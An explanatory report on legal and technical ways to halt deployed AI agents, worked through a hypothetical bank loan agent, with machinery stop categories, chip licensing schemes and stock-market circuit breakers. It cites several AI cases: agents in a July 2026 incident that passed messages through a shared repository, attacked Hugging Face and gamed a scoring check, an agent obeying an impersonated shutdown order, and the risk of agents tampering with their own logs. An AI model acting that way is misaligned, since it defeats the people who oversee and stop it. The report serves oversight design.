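# Kill switches and circuit breakers for deployed AI systems: the legal proposals and their trade-offs

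## How a deployed AI system is built, run and supervised

A kill switch lets an authorised person shut down an AI system or cut off its ability to act. A circuit breaker automatically restricts or halts a system when a monitored measure, such as the number of payments per hour, crosses a set limit, and the restriction lasts until conditions for restarting are met. Both ideas are older than AI. Escalators, chemical plants and railways have emergency stops, and the law has rules on who may use them. Lawmakers are now applying the idea to software. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for systems in uses that the Act lists as high-risk. A South Korean statute provides for the emergency shutdown of certain digital services, and in July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch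 Act.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues that the word "switch" misleads because a switch is a device, while stopping a running system also takes rules about who may act and on what evidence. The makeup of deployed AI systems supports his view, since they are rarely one thing under one firm's control.

### Models, systems and agents

A model is a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that turns an input, usually text, into an output. To use it, someone has to load it onto computers, send it inputs and do something with the outputs. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. Engineers mostly say "foundation model", and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the two terms as largely synonymous.

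An AI system is a model together with the software around it, including an interface, standing instructions, filters and connections to data. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT models run inside it. Under the legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a system infers from its inputs what to produce, such as a forecast, text, advice or a decision, and its output can affect the physical or digital world.

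An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks through tools such as browsers, databases and payment services, with little human involvement. The EU AI Act does not define the term. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will count as a system because it usually has some form of interface, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) agrees that most agents are systems under the Act, but adds that many will not be high-risk, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems.

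The most useful distinction for stopping an agent is between the model and the program that runs it. A model can only produce text, such as a request to send an email. A separate program reads the text and, if its permissions allow, uses its own password or digital key to reach the mail server. This software, usually called the orchestration layer, directs one or more agents, passes them tasks and connects them to tools. Perez concludes that because the program is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a key or closing an account will stop it whatever the model produces. Text in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until a program executes it, but a program with broad permissions will execute such text as part of its normal operation.

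### A bank's loan agent

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to handle 10,000 consumer loan applications a day. When an application arrives through the bank's website, the orchestration layer passes it to the model, which requests the applicant's credit record. The orchestration layer fetches the record with a key issued by the bank and returns it to the model. The model may also request other information, such as income or existing debts, before it produces a credit assessment and a decision. The orchestration layer then sends the applicant a letter and, if the loan is approved, instructs the bank's payment system to release the money. The bank bought the agent from a software vendor, which built it on another company's model and runs it in a third company's cloud.

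If applications arrive evenly round the clock, the agent handles about seven a minute. A clerk who spent three minutes on each would need 500 hours, or more than sixty working shifts, to review one day's applications. The bank's staff therefore cannot approve every decision, and they supervise by looking at totals, samples and complaints. If a fault starts at six on a Friday evening and nobody notices until eight on Monday morning, the agent will have handled nearly 26,000 applications in the meantime.

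Credit scoring makes the agent a high-risk system. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives scoring that denies someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use. The Act's list, as Statewatch reproduces it in *Annex I*, covers systems intended to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", with an exception for fraud detection. Because the list refers to natural persons, an agent that scored only companies would fall outside it under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), even if the agent also assessed an owner who was backing the company's loan.

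The European Commission's draft guidelines would leave the vendor and the bank little room to avoid the high-risk label by redesigning the agent. If the vendor split it into scoring, letter-writing and payment modules, each harmless on paper, the Commission would still treat them as one system, because they are linked and jointly influence a decision about a person. The draft expressly extends this rule to agentic set-ups. Adding functions would not help either, since the law firm William Fry reads the guidelines to mean that a system that evaluates creditworthiness is high-risk whatever else it does. Putting a clerk at the end of the process would not change the classification. Human involvement can count only as part of showing that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory, and that exemption is closed to any system that profiles people. The guidelines are a draft for consultation,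 so the details could change. The duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Readiness* in the National Law Review.

### Four firms and what each controls

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. In the loan example, the model company is the provider of a general-purpose model, the vendor is the provider of the high-risk system, and the bank is the deployer. The Act uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A cloud company that only rents out servers does not obviously fit any of these roles, although it can switch the servers off.

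| Firm | Role under the AI Act | What it controls | What it is placed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose model | The model, and whether it answers requests | How the model behaves across many customers |
| Software vendor | Provider of the high-risk system | The orchestration layer, the agent's instructions and its updates | How the agent works, and what its logs contain |
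| Bank | Deployer | Its own records, payment system and keys, and the decision to use the agent at all | Its customers, their complaints, its lending rules |
| Cloud host | None for hosting alone | The servers on which the vendor's software runs | Traffic and load, and little about lending |

The roles in the table can overlap or change. One company can be both model provider and system provider, as when a model developer sells its own agent. A deployer can also become a provider. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, if the bank had bought a general office assistant and adapted it to score borrowers, the bank would take on the provider's duties. They add that the original provider would have to help the bank with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its product for high-risk use.

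Legal responsibility for using a system also does not depend on being able to operate its controls. *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker on the Commission's guidelines for the Act's transparency rules, quotes the test for a deployer. The deployer is responsible for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used, and this responsibility "does not necessarily require technical control". Our bank is the deployer even if it cannot alter the vendor's code.

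Knowledge is similarly scattered. Gardhouse and colleagues write that model providers generally have more technical expertise and resources, while system providers and deployers know more about the setting in which the system works. The model company cannot fully foresee what will go wrong once the vendor has connected its model to particular tools and the bank has started using it with particular borrowers. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore argue that managing an agent's risks cannot be finished before release and has to continue while the agent runs.

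### The monitoring cycle

Supervision of a running system is a repeating cycle. The software logs what the agent received, which tools it used, what it decided and how much it paid out. Monitoring software compares the running totals with expected ranges and raises an alarm if, for example, refusals in one district double overnight. Staff at the bank or the vendor then investigate. If they find a fault, they correct it, perhaps by changing the agent's instructions, removing a tool, returning to an earlier version or halting the agent, and then check the logs to see whether the correction worked.

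If the harm is serious enough, an incident report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems in use and can order them corrected, withdrawn or recalled. Under the European Commission's text of the definitions, a "serious incident" is one that involves death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. For a lender, the last of these is the most likely, for instance if the agent turned down applicants because of their ethnic origin.

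The Act requires the provider, here the vendor, to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to spot any need for immediate correction. But most of that experience comes from the bank, where refused customers complain. If the bank does not pass complaints on, the vendor will have only logs to review.

Logs are especially limited for supervising agents, because an agent can fail through a series of actions that each look acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted stock to demand, but it ended the month with a small loss after repeatedly selling novelty metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An alarm could not have caught this from one output, since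 any single discount might have passed for ordinary salesmanship. A loan agent that grew slightly more generous with each persuasive applicant would be hard to catch for the same reason, so whoever sets its alarms has to decide which totals to watch and over how long a period.

### Four questions for any stopping rule

Perez breaks the problem of stopping an AI system into four parts. Technical affordances cover what can be stopped, at what point, how fast, and with what collateral damage. Interruption authority covers who may stop it and over whose objection. Epistemic triggers cover what evidence is enough to justify a stop. Epistemic standing covers whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop.

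The red button beside an escalator is a simple kill switch. It stops the steps at once, which in a real emergency is nearly always safer than letting them run. Anyone present may press it. The evidence is a person visibly in trouble, which takes no expertise to recognise.

Even so, an emergency stop button can fail to prevent harm. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two people pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another person in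 July, it was stopped within about two minutes. These two events prove little about the campaign, but they suggest that the button's usefulness depends on people's readiness to press it.

The opposite failure is needlessly stopping a machine that was doing no harm. An escalator's emergency stop is abrupt and can throw riders off their feet, so operators use a gentler "glide stop" for ordinary halts. London's railway byelaws punish anyone who sets off an emergency system without reasonable cause. Washington's transit authority, fearing pranksters, for a time didn't publicise its escalator stop buttons. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when an escalator caught their clothing. Prominent signs make rescue quicker but also make pranks easier, so the authority had to weigh one against the other.

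These questions are harder to answer for the loan agent, because different parties control its parts and a halt in one place may leave work running in another. Perez argues that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none can stop all of it. That seems right in general but a little too pessimistic for this case. The bank issued the keys to its own payment system, so it could revoke them and at least keep more money from leaving, even if the vendor's software went on processing applications in the cloud.

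Getting evidence is harder, because unjust and justified refusals arrive in the same kind of polite letter. The wrong may appear only as a pattern across thousands of decisions. The firms running the agent are the first to see that pattern and, in Perez's account, largely judge it for themselves. He adds that a sufficiently capable agent might tamper with the record they use to judge it.

It may also be unclear whose knowledge counts, because the evidence for stopping an agent can be spread among several parties. A borrower may know that the agent has confused her file with that of someone with the same name. The bank's complaints desk may have forty similar letters, the vendor's engineers may have noticed an unusual rise in failed record searches, and the model company may have heard of the same fault from a different customer. Perez finds no mechanism in current law for combining this evidence.

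## Kill switches: what can be shut off and what keeps running

### What counts as a kill switch

A kill switch can either shut an AI system down or cut off its ability to act, and for agents the second matters more. If the loan agent lost all access to the bank's systems, its model could keep producing credit decisions, but no letters or payments would go out. Either way, a person has to trigger the kill switch, which distinguishes it from a circuit breaker.

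A shutdown order needs a check that the person giving it is authorised. Perez cites a real case in which a stranger used the owner's name as his display name and told an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. The agent did all three. Perez concludes that the systems that verify who is giving the order and carry it out should work independently of the agent.

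In public debate, people use the phrase more loosely. NDTV Profit, for example, describes a proposed kill switch that would "halt, throttle or isolate" AI systems. Some measures called kill switches leave the system running. If the loan agent were throttled to 1,000 applications a day, it would still make the same mistakes, at a tenth of the speed. Revoking a credential (a password or digital key) removes one ability. Without its payment key, the agent cannot release money, but it can still send letters. Revoking all of its credentials does amount to a kill switch.

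Rolling back a system means replacing its current version with an earlier one, after which the agent resumes operating immediately. This does not undo decisions the faulty version has already made. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of design practices, likens a control that immediately turns off the AI component to a kill switch. It separately describes a fallback for reversing a decision, which returns the system to its state before it carried out that decision.

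Withdrawing a product from the market ends its supply, but copies already installed can keep running. A recall under the AI Act can also include disabling a system that deployers already have. The difference almost disappears when a developer runs the model on its own servers. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Any agent that relied on them stopped getting answers.

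### Six places to halt an agent

Suppose that fraudsters have found a form of words that persuades the loan agent to approve applications it should refuse. The bank notices at eleven one morning and decides to halt the agent. At that moment 60 applications are half done:

- 40 have no decision yet.
- 15 have a decision (nine approvals and six refusals) but no letter.
- 5 have an approval letter, but the orchestration layer has not yet ordered the payment.

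The bank's payment system is also about to release 12 queued payments that the agent ordered a few minutes ago. New applications are arriving at about seven a minute.

Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent like this one: the model's output, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply.

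The model company controls two of these. It can refuse this agent's requests, which stops new output, or take down the servers that run the model, which usually affects other customers too. Either way, the vendor's program keeps running and can carry out whatever the model has already requested. The nine approved applicants would still get their letters and money, provided the program uses a standard letter and needs nothing more from the model. If the vendor has set the program to switch to another company's model when the first fails to respond, the agent would keep working. If the vendor runs an openly published model on its own machines, the model's developer might have no switch at all. NDTV Profit also mentions this limit.

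The bank controls most of the interfaces to tools because it issued the keys. If it revokes only the payment key, the agent will go on approving borrowers and writing to them, and the bank will accumulate loans that it has promised but is not paying out. Perez adds that a program denied one tool may retry, substitute another or route the task through a different channel. Retrying does no harm while the key is revoked, but a program that has stored an hour of failed payment orders could send them all as soon as someone restores the key. The bank also cannot stop letters that go out through the vendor's mail service, because it controls only the keys it issued.

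The vendor or the cloud host can shut down the server that runs the program, which halts all 60 applications but leaves the model available to other customers. Keeping the program off is harder, because engineers design cloud software to survive the loss of a machine. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article for the financial technology industry, points out that copies of the software may restart elsewhere, traffic may move to another region and queued tasks may continue to run. Whoever stops the server has to turn off the automatic restart first.

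The processors and the power supply are blunter places to intervene. A chip maker or regulator might one day control processors directly, but Perez observes that export controls currently govern who may acquire advanced chips, not how owners run them. For the bank, losing the processors would be much like losing the model's servers, because the vendor's program is ordinary software that can run on ordinary machines. Cutting the power to a data centre stops everything running there, including other customers' systems, and may destroy or corrupt the logs of what the agent did. A-Team Insight warns that in capital markets, trading systems, settlement and compliance archives may all depend on the same infrastructure.

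The table shows how a halt at each site affects the loan agent, assuming nobody does anything else and letters go through the bank's own mail system.

| Where the halt happens | Who can do it | The 60 unfinished applications | Loans still paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Model company | 40 stall; the 15 decided applicants get their letters | 26 |
| Tool interfaces, payment key only | Bank | Decisions and letters continue | 12 |
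| Tool interfaces, all keys | Bank | All stall, while the program may keep retrying | 12 |
| Program's server | Vendor or cloud host | All stall, unless the program restarts elsewhere | 12 |
| Model's servers | Model company | As for the model's output; other customers lose the model too | 26 |
| Processors running the model | Their operator now; a chip maker or regulator under some proposals | As for the model's servers | 26 |
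| Power to the program's data centre | Data centre or utility | All stall, perhaps with their records lost | 12 |

The 26 loans are the 12 in the queue, the five for borrowers who already had letters and the nine for approved borrowers who did not. No row shows zero, because the queue belongs to the bank's payment system, not to the agent. Perez calls these effects the "blind spot" of stopping, since pending actions continue and completed changes remain. But the bank can hold pending payments by freezing its queue. A-Team Insight lists freezing task queues among the control points that firms need, and in this example it is the most valuable one the bank has.

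Perez does not claim that his six sites are exhaustive, and he identifies another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been communicating through a shared repository of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Closing that channel would have been another way to interrupt them, but no law in his survey addresses it.

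### What machine builders know about stopping

Engineers distinguish between ways of stopping a machine because a sudden halt can itself be dangerous. IEC 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, sets out three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises. In category 0, the machine's actuators (the motors and other parts that move it) lose power immediately, so the stop is uncontrolled. In category 1, the actuators keep power until the machine has come to a controlled stop, and then lose it. In category 2, the machine comes to a controlled stop and the actuators keep power afterwards.

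A category 1 stop can cut power only slightly later than a category 0 stop. The manual for one industrial robot controller, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, describes a category 1 stop in which the robot's motors bring it to a halt and lose power after about one second. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 may be used in an emergency, but category 2 is only for changing operating mode. This is presumably because a machine with live motors can start moving again.

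These definitions are useful for software because they concern power to the actuators, which need not mean power to the whole machine. An agent acts through its tools, which need keys to work. A category 0 stop for the loan agent would therefore mean revoking all its keys at once, leaving the 60 applications at whatever stage they had reached. Shutting down the server is cruder because it also stops the record-keeping.

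In a category 1 stop, the orchestration layer would stop accepting new applications, bring each open one to a point where a clerk could take over, record its status, and only then lose its keys. In a category 2 stop, it would take the same steps but keep its keys and wait. That would be fine for installing an update, but in an emergency it would leave a suspect agent able to act.

The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories, and Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* adds that a category 0 stop requires a reset to the initial state. The software equivalent is to clear the stored work before restoring the keys, so that the program does not restart and send yesterday's payment orders.

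A controlled stop is less reliable in software than in a lathe, because the program has to carry out its own wind-down. If the program is faulty, or if the model can influence the wind-down, it may go wrong or never finish. One remedy is to run the wind-down with conventional code that makes no calls to the model, and to set a deadline after which the bank revokes the keys even if the wind-down hasn't finished. The bank also has to stop accepting applications early in the process. At seven applications a minute, a five-minute wind-down that kept accepting them would add 35 to the 60.

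### Why a safe state is hard to define

Machine designers must say in advance what state a controlled stop will end in. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the specification of each safety function must include the event that triggers it and the reaction needed to reach the intended safe state. For a metal press with its guard open, the safe state is usually standing still, which an inspector can check by looking. The AI Act also expects a high-risk system to halt in a safe state, but Perez finds that neither the Act nor any other instrument in his survey of forty defines the term.

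For an agent, the term has to mean a condition in which the halted system does no further harm and its unfinished work is accounted for. Stopping the agent guarantees neither. Suppose the bank has revoked every key and frozen the queue in time. Seventeen borrowers still hold approval letters but no money, and some may already have put down a deposit on a car. The bank can write to them again, but that won't undo the first letter, and no technical control can settle whether the bank owes them the loans.

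A bank can cancel a payment order while it is still in the bank's own queue. Once the money has reached another bank, the first bank needs someone else's cooperation to get it back, and a fraudster will have moved it on. Halting the agent also does not help an applicant it has wrongly refused, who is harmed for as long as the refusal stands.

The designer therefore needs to define a safe state for each kind of unfinished work before anything goes wrong. The bank might put the 40 undecided applicants in a clerk's queue and send them a note about the delay. It would hold the 12 payments until a member of staff has looked at them. There may be no safe state for letters already delivered, in which case the bank needs a list of the people it has to contact.

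Perez proposes making more of these actions recallable by legally requiring a delay between certain instructions and their irreversible effects. Transfers would wait before settling, deletions would stay recoverable for a time, and messages would be held before release. If the bank held every payment for an hour, and the agent approved half of all applications, about 200 payments would be waiting at any moment instead of 12, and the bank could stop them all. However, every honest borrower would wait an extra hour. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, with exceptions where the delay itself is dangerous. Consumer loans look like better candidates for a delay than payments for emergency medical treatment, which should probably be exempt.

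### The order of a shutdown

Perez's numbering of the sites is not a shutdown sequence, and he finds no law that specifies one. As a rule of thumb, the loan example suggests stopping irreversible actions first and shutting down whatever holds the evidence last.

The bank first freezes the payment queue. It owns the queue, so it needs nobody's permission, and a false alarm would delay payment to 12 borrowers only slightly. It then revokes the agent's keys to the payment and mail systems, so no new payment or letter can go out, whatever the model or the program does. The bank's website stops sending in applications and tells customers to expect a delay. Because these steps all happen inside the bank's own systems, staff who had rehearsed them could probably finish within minutes.

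Next, the vendor disables automatic restart in every region and copies the program's logs and list of open applications to storage the program cannot alter. Then it shuts the program down. The model company cancels the key this agent uses to reach the model, without cutting off the company's other customers. Nobody shuts off the processors or the power. In the machinery standard's terms, the bank has made a category 0 stop of the agent's ability to act, giving the vendor time for a controlled stop of everything else.

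With this shutdown order, none of the 12 queued loans has gone out and all 60 applications are at a known stage. If the bank had called the model company first, 26 loans could have gone out while everyone waited for the agent to stop. If the vendor had shut down its server first, 12 loans would have gone out, and it might have been unclear which of the 15 applicants with decisions had received letters.

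The bank also has to confirm that the stop worked. Its payment system will refuse any order that uses a revoked key, and it should log each refusal. If the attempts continue after the vendor has reported that the program is off, a copy is still running. According to Perez, the AI Act's duties to notify other parties don't require anyone to make this check. He also argues that, before deployment, an interruption plan should bind every party whose cooperation is needed for a stop. For the bank, the plan would at least have to require the vendor to answer calls on Sundays.

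A clerk will first need the records for each of the 72 cases, which should include the application, the data the agent fetched, the model's output, every tool request and its time, and any letter or payment order. At three minutes a case, one person could work through them in under four hours. Investigators will also want to know which versions of the model and the agent's instructions were in use, who ordered the stop, and when each firm acted.

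No single firm holds all of these records. The bank has the letters and payments, the vendor has the tool requests, the model company knows which version of its model answered, and the cloud host knows when the servers started and stopped. According to Perez, the AI Kill Switch Act is the only proposal he examined that requires preserving the model and its telemetry, the automatic record of its operation, when a stop is ordered. Perez also recommends keeping essential records where the agent cannot reach them, because it may have altered its own logs before anyone stopped it. The bank's payment ledger qualifies if the agent could submit orders but not edit entries.

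An orderly shutdown does nothing about the loans the agent paid out before eleven o'clock. If the fault had gone unnoticed over a weekend, a clerk would have needed about 1,300 hours to review that weekend's applications.

### Processors that run only while someone renews a licence

With all of these controls, the agent keeps running until somebody stops it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes the opposite default for AI processors, with chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission to run. His main concern is stolen or diverted chips, because a chip that is shielded and disconnected from the internet in an unknown location cannot receive a signal to turn off. A loan agent that misbehaves in a reputable data centre is a rather different problem.

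The design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block stores a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever can authorise use. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number, so old licences can't be reused. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

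One failed block can spoil a calculation, so a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that each block has about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a processor for training and running AI models.

This scheme has not been built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 hardware controls and places built-in off-switches among those that still require research and development, meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari relies on an estimate that hardware controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If the leading chip firms began now,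 they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. Petrie acknowledges that the scheme needs substantial work from the firms that design the chips.

Some related measures are closer to deployment. Cloud companies already commonly suspend customers' accounts, and Ansari classes this measure as deployable now, although it does not work on chips on a customer's own premises. Ansari also describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND under which a chip with an expired licence would run at one per cent of its normal performance. The proposal resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme for unlocking processor features, and the H100 already contains security hardware that designers could build on.

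Even a finished version would be a poor way to stop the loan agent. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not disable legitimate users. If a regulator decided to stop the agent just after issuing a three-day licence, the agent could handle up to 30,000 more applications before the licence expired. Letting the basic licence lapse would also stop everything else on the chip, including other customers' work, though Petrie mentions licences for particular models or tasks as a possible extension. Within the loan system, the halt would stop only the model, not the vendor's program or the bank's payment queue. The design makes more sense for a model that nobody should be running anywhere, or for chips outside the control of any cooperative firm.

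Relying on licence renewal also creates new risks. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips that relied on them would stop for good, and anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign.

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because whoever can withhold licences has leverage over every country that uses the chips, and many states would not accept that. Researchers have suggested requiring the agreement of several governments, but nobody has worked out the details. Perez sees one legal advantage in reversing the default, because a licence could move the decision to halt an agent from the firms that run it to somebody else. He adds that the benefit would depend on who that was and what evidence they had.

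## Circuit breakers: automatic stops set off by monitoring

A circuit breaker is software that monitors the loan agent and restricts it automatically. Unlike a kill switch, it can act if the agent develops a fault on a Friday evening and nobody looks at it until Monday, but it will sometimes restrict the agent when nothing is wrong.

### The parts of a breaker

A circuit breaker needs a measured signal, a limit, an automatic restriction and a rule for restarting. Suppose the loan agent approves half of its 10,000 daily applications and the average loan is €5,000, so the bank pays out about €1 million an hour. The bank could measure hourly payments and set a limit of €1.5 million. Once the total passed that limit, the payment system would hold all further payments until a named manager had checked the last hour's approvals. The automatic hold distinguishes this from an alarm. Setting the restart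 rule in advance means staff do not have to decide what counts as safe to resume while customers are waiting.

Software engineers use the term for a narrower device, which Michael Nygard popularised in his book *Release It!* (2007). A program that depends on another program can tie itself up by calling again and again after the other has failed. A breaker placed between them has three states, and the names come from electrical wiring, where current flows through a closed circuit:

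- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: failures have passed the limit, so the breaker rejects every call at once.
- Half-open: after a set wait, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed it closes, and if they fail it opens again.

(Machine-learning papers also use the name for something unrelated, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful output.)

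This kind of breaker would work well if the loan agent's credit bureau went offline, because it is easy to detect whether a search has returned an answer. The breaker might open after 20 failed searches in a minute, then try three searches five minutes later.

Testing whether an agent is behaving properly again is much harder. If a fault spoils one decision in a hundred, three trial applications will all look fine 97 per cent of the time. The bank would need about 300 trial applications for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one bad decision, and a clerk who spent three minutes on each would need 15 hours to check them. A restart rule for an agent therefore has to depend on whether anyone has found and fixed the cause, as well as on whether the last few outputs looked normal.

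Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI restarted its agents too early. By 4 July the agents had overloaded Artifactory, a shared repository of software components that they were using to exchange messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its security team closed a known route to administrator rights, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders of that response did not know that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, although another internal team had seen an agent doing so in late May. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, the rebuilt service went online early on 6 July, and the agents were back on the open internet 47 hours later, just after midnight on 8 July. In between, three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed. A restart rule that counted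 failed attempts as well as successful ones might have halted the evaluations again before the agents got out.

Anthropic was more careful when it restored access to the two models it withdrew in June 2026. The US government had ordered the halt, citing a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Perez recounts that Anthropic trained a filter to block that method and that access returned in stages, ending with worldwide release on 1 July. No circuit breaker caused this halt, but the condition for restarting matched the reason for stopping. Perez finds that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect the restart.

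### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since the crash of October 1987, so they offer the best evidence of how automatic stops work in practice. In the United States, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Falls of 7 per cent halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

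Article 48 of MiFID II, the EU's directive on financial markets, requires exchanges to be able to halt or constrain trading temporarily in an emergency or after a significant price movement over a short period. EU law sets no percentages for these limits. Under the text published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, each exchange must set its own, based on how easily an asset trades, how the market works and who uses it. The exchange reports its limits to the national authority, and publishes the circumstances that lead to a halt and the principles behind the limits. If an exchange fails to halt disorderly trading, the authority can step in. Exchanges must also have milder controls that reject orders above preset sizes or prices and slow the flow of orders when their systems near capacity.

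ESMA has since tried to make the calibration more systematic with draft standards it sent to the European Commission in April 2025, according to The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025). The standards would have exchanges set limits by asset class, considering characteristics such as volatility, and base changes on statistical evidence where possible. An AI equivalent would have a bank set different limits for a loan agent and a customer-service agent, and expect it to have data to support both.

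The losses of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, show what can happen when exceeding a limit does not automatically restrict trading. In late July 2012 Knight installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers and missed the last. When the software went live on 1 August, an instruction meant for it activated an old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because it did not register that they had been filled. In 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in its 2013 order against the firm that the account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but that nothing connected the limit to the system sending the orders. Staff had also failed to act on 97 internal emails that mentioned the error before the market opened. Once trading began, they removed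 the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made the problem worse.

Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which remains in British law under the heading *Resilience of Trading Systems*, now requires trading firms in the EU to have a kill switch for such cases. A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one and leave the rest. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw the orders at once, though the firm does not need a single button. Cancelling orders would have limited Knight's losses but not undone them, because the rule covers only unexecuted orders and most of the damage came from completed trades.

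Exchanges have a second switch. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority keeps in its handbook, requires an exchange to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member is technically unable to do so, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. The party receiving the orders can therefore stop them even if the sender has lost control. For the loan agent, the receiving party is the bank's payment system, so the bank should put its breaker there.

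### Do halts calm markets?

A trading halt is meant to give people time to find out what is happening and bring in money to buy. But investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes prices towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, used a mathematical model to show how it could arise. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, a breaker makes the price more likely to hit the limit as it gets close, and it raises volatility even though it narrows the daily price range.

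China's experience fits the theory. From 1 January 2016, a 5 per cent fall in the main index of large Chinese companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall ended it for the day. Both limits were reached on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January the market opened at 9.30, paused within 15 minutes, reopened, and closed for the day before 10.00. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, after four trading days. It acknowledged a magnet effect but denied that the breaker was the main cause of the fall. Because the two limits were only two percentage points apart, anyone still holding shares at the reopening had good reason to sell immediately. The first two American limits are six points apart.

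Other evidence is more favourable. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (Lauterbach and Ben-Zion, 1993), a study of the Tel Aviv exchange during the 1987 crash, found that halts reduced the next day's imbalance between buyers and sellers and the initial loss, but made no difference to where prices ended up. A working group of American exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the March 2020 halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, its members run or trade on those markets, and nobody can observe how March 2020 would have gone without halts. On balance, halts seem able to give traders more time, provided that they don't rush to trade before the next halt begins.

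People exploiting a loan agent can respond to a known limit, even though the agent itself does not sell in a panic. Fraudsters who learned that payments stop at €1.5 million an hour could stay below that rate or rush their applications in before the breaker tripped. An agent might also adapt to a known limit. During the July incident, some OpenAI agents read the published code for scoring their test and kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's own version did not contain. The disclosure rule in Article 48 is a sensible model because the supervisor receives the actual limits and the public receives only the principles.

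### Which signals could trip a breaker on an agent

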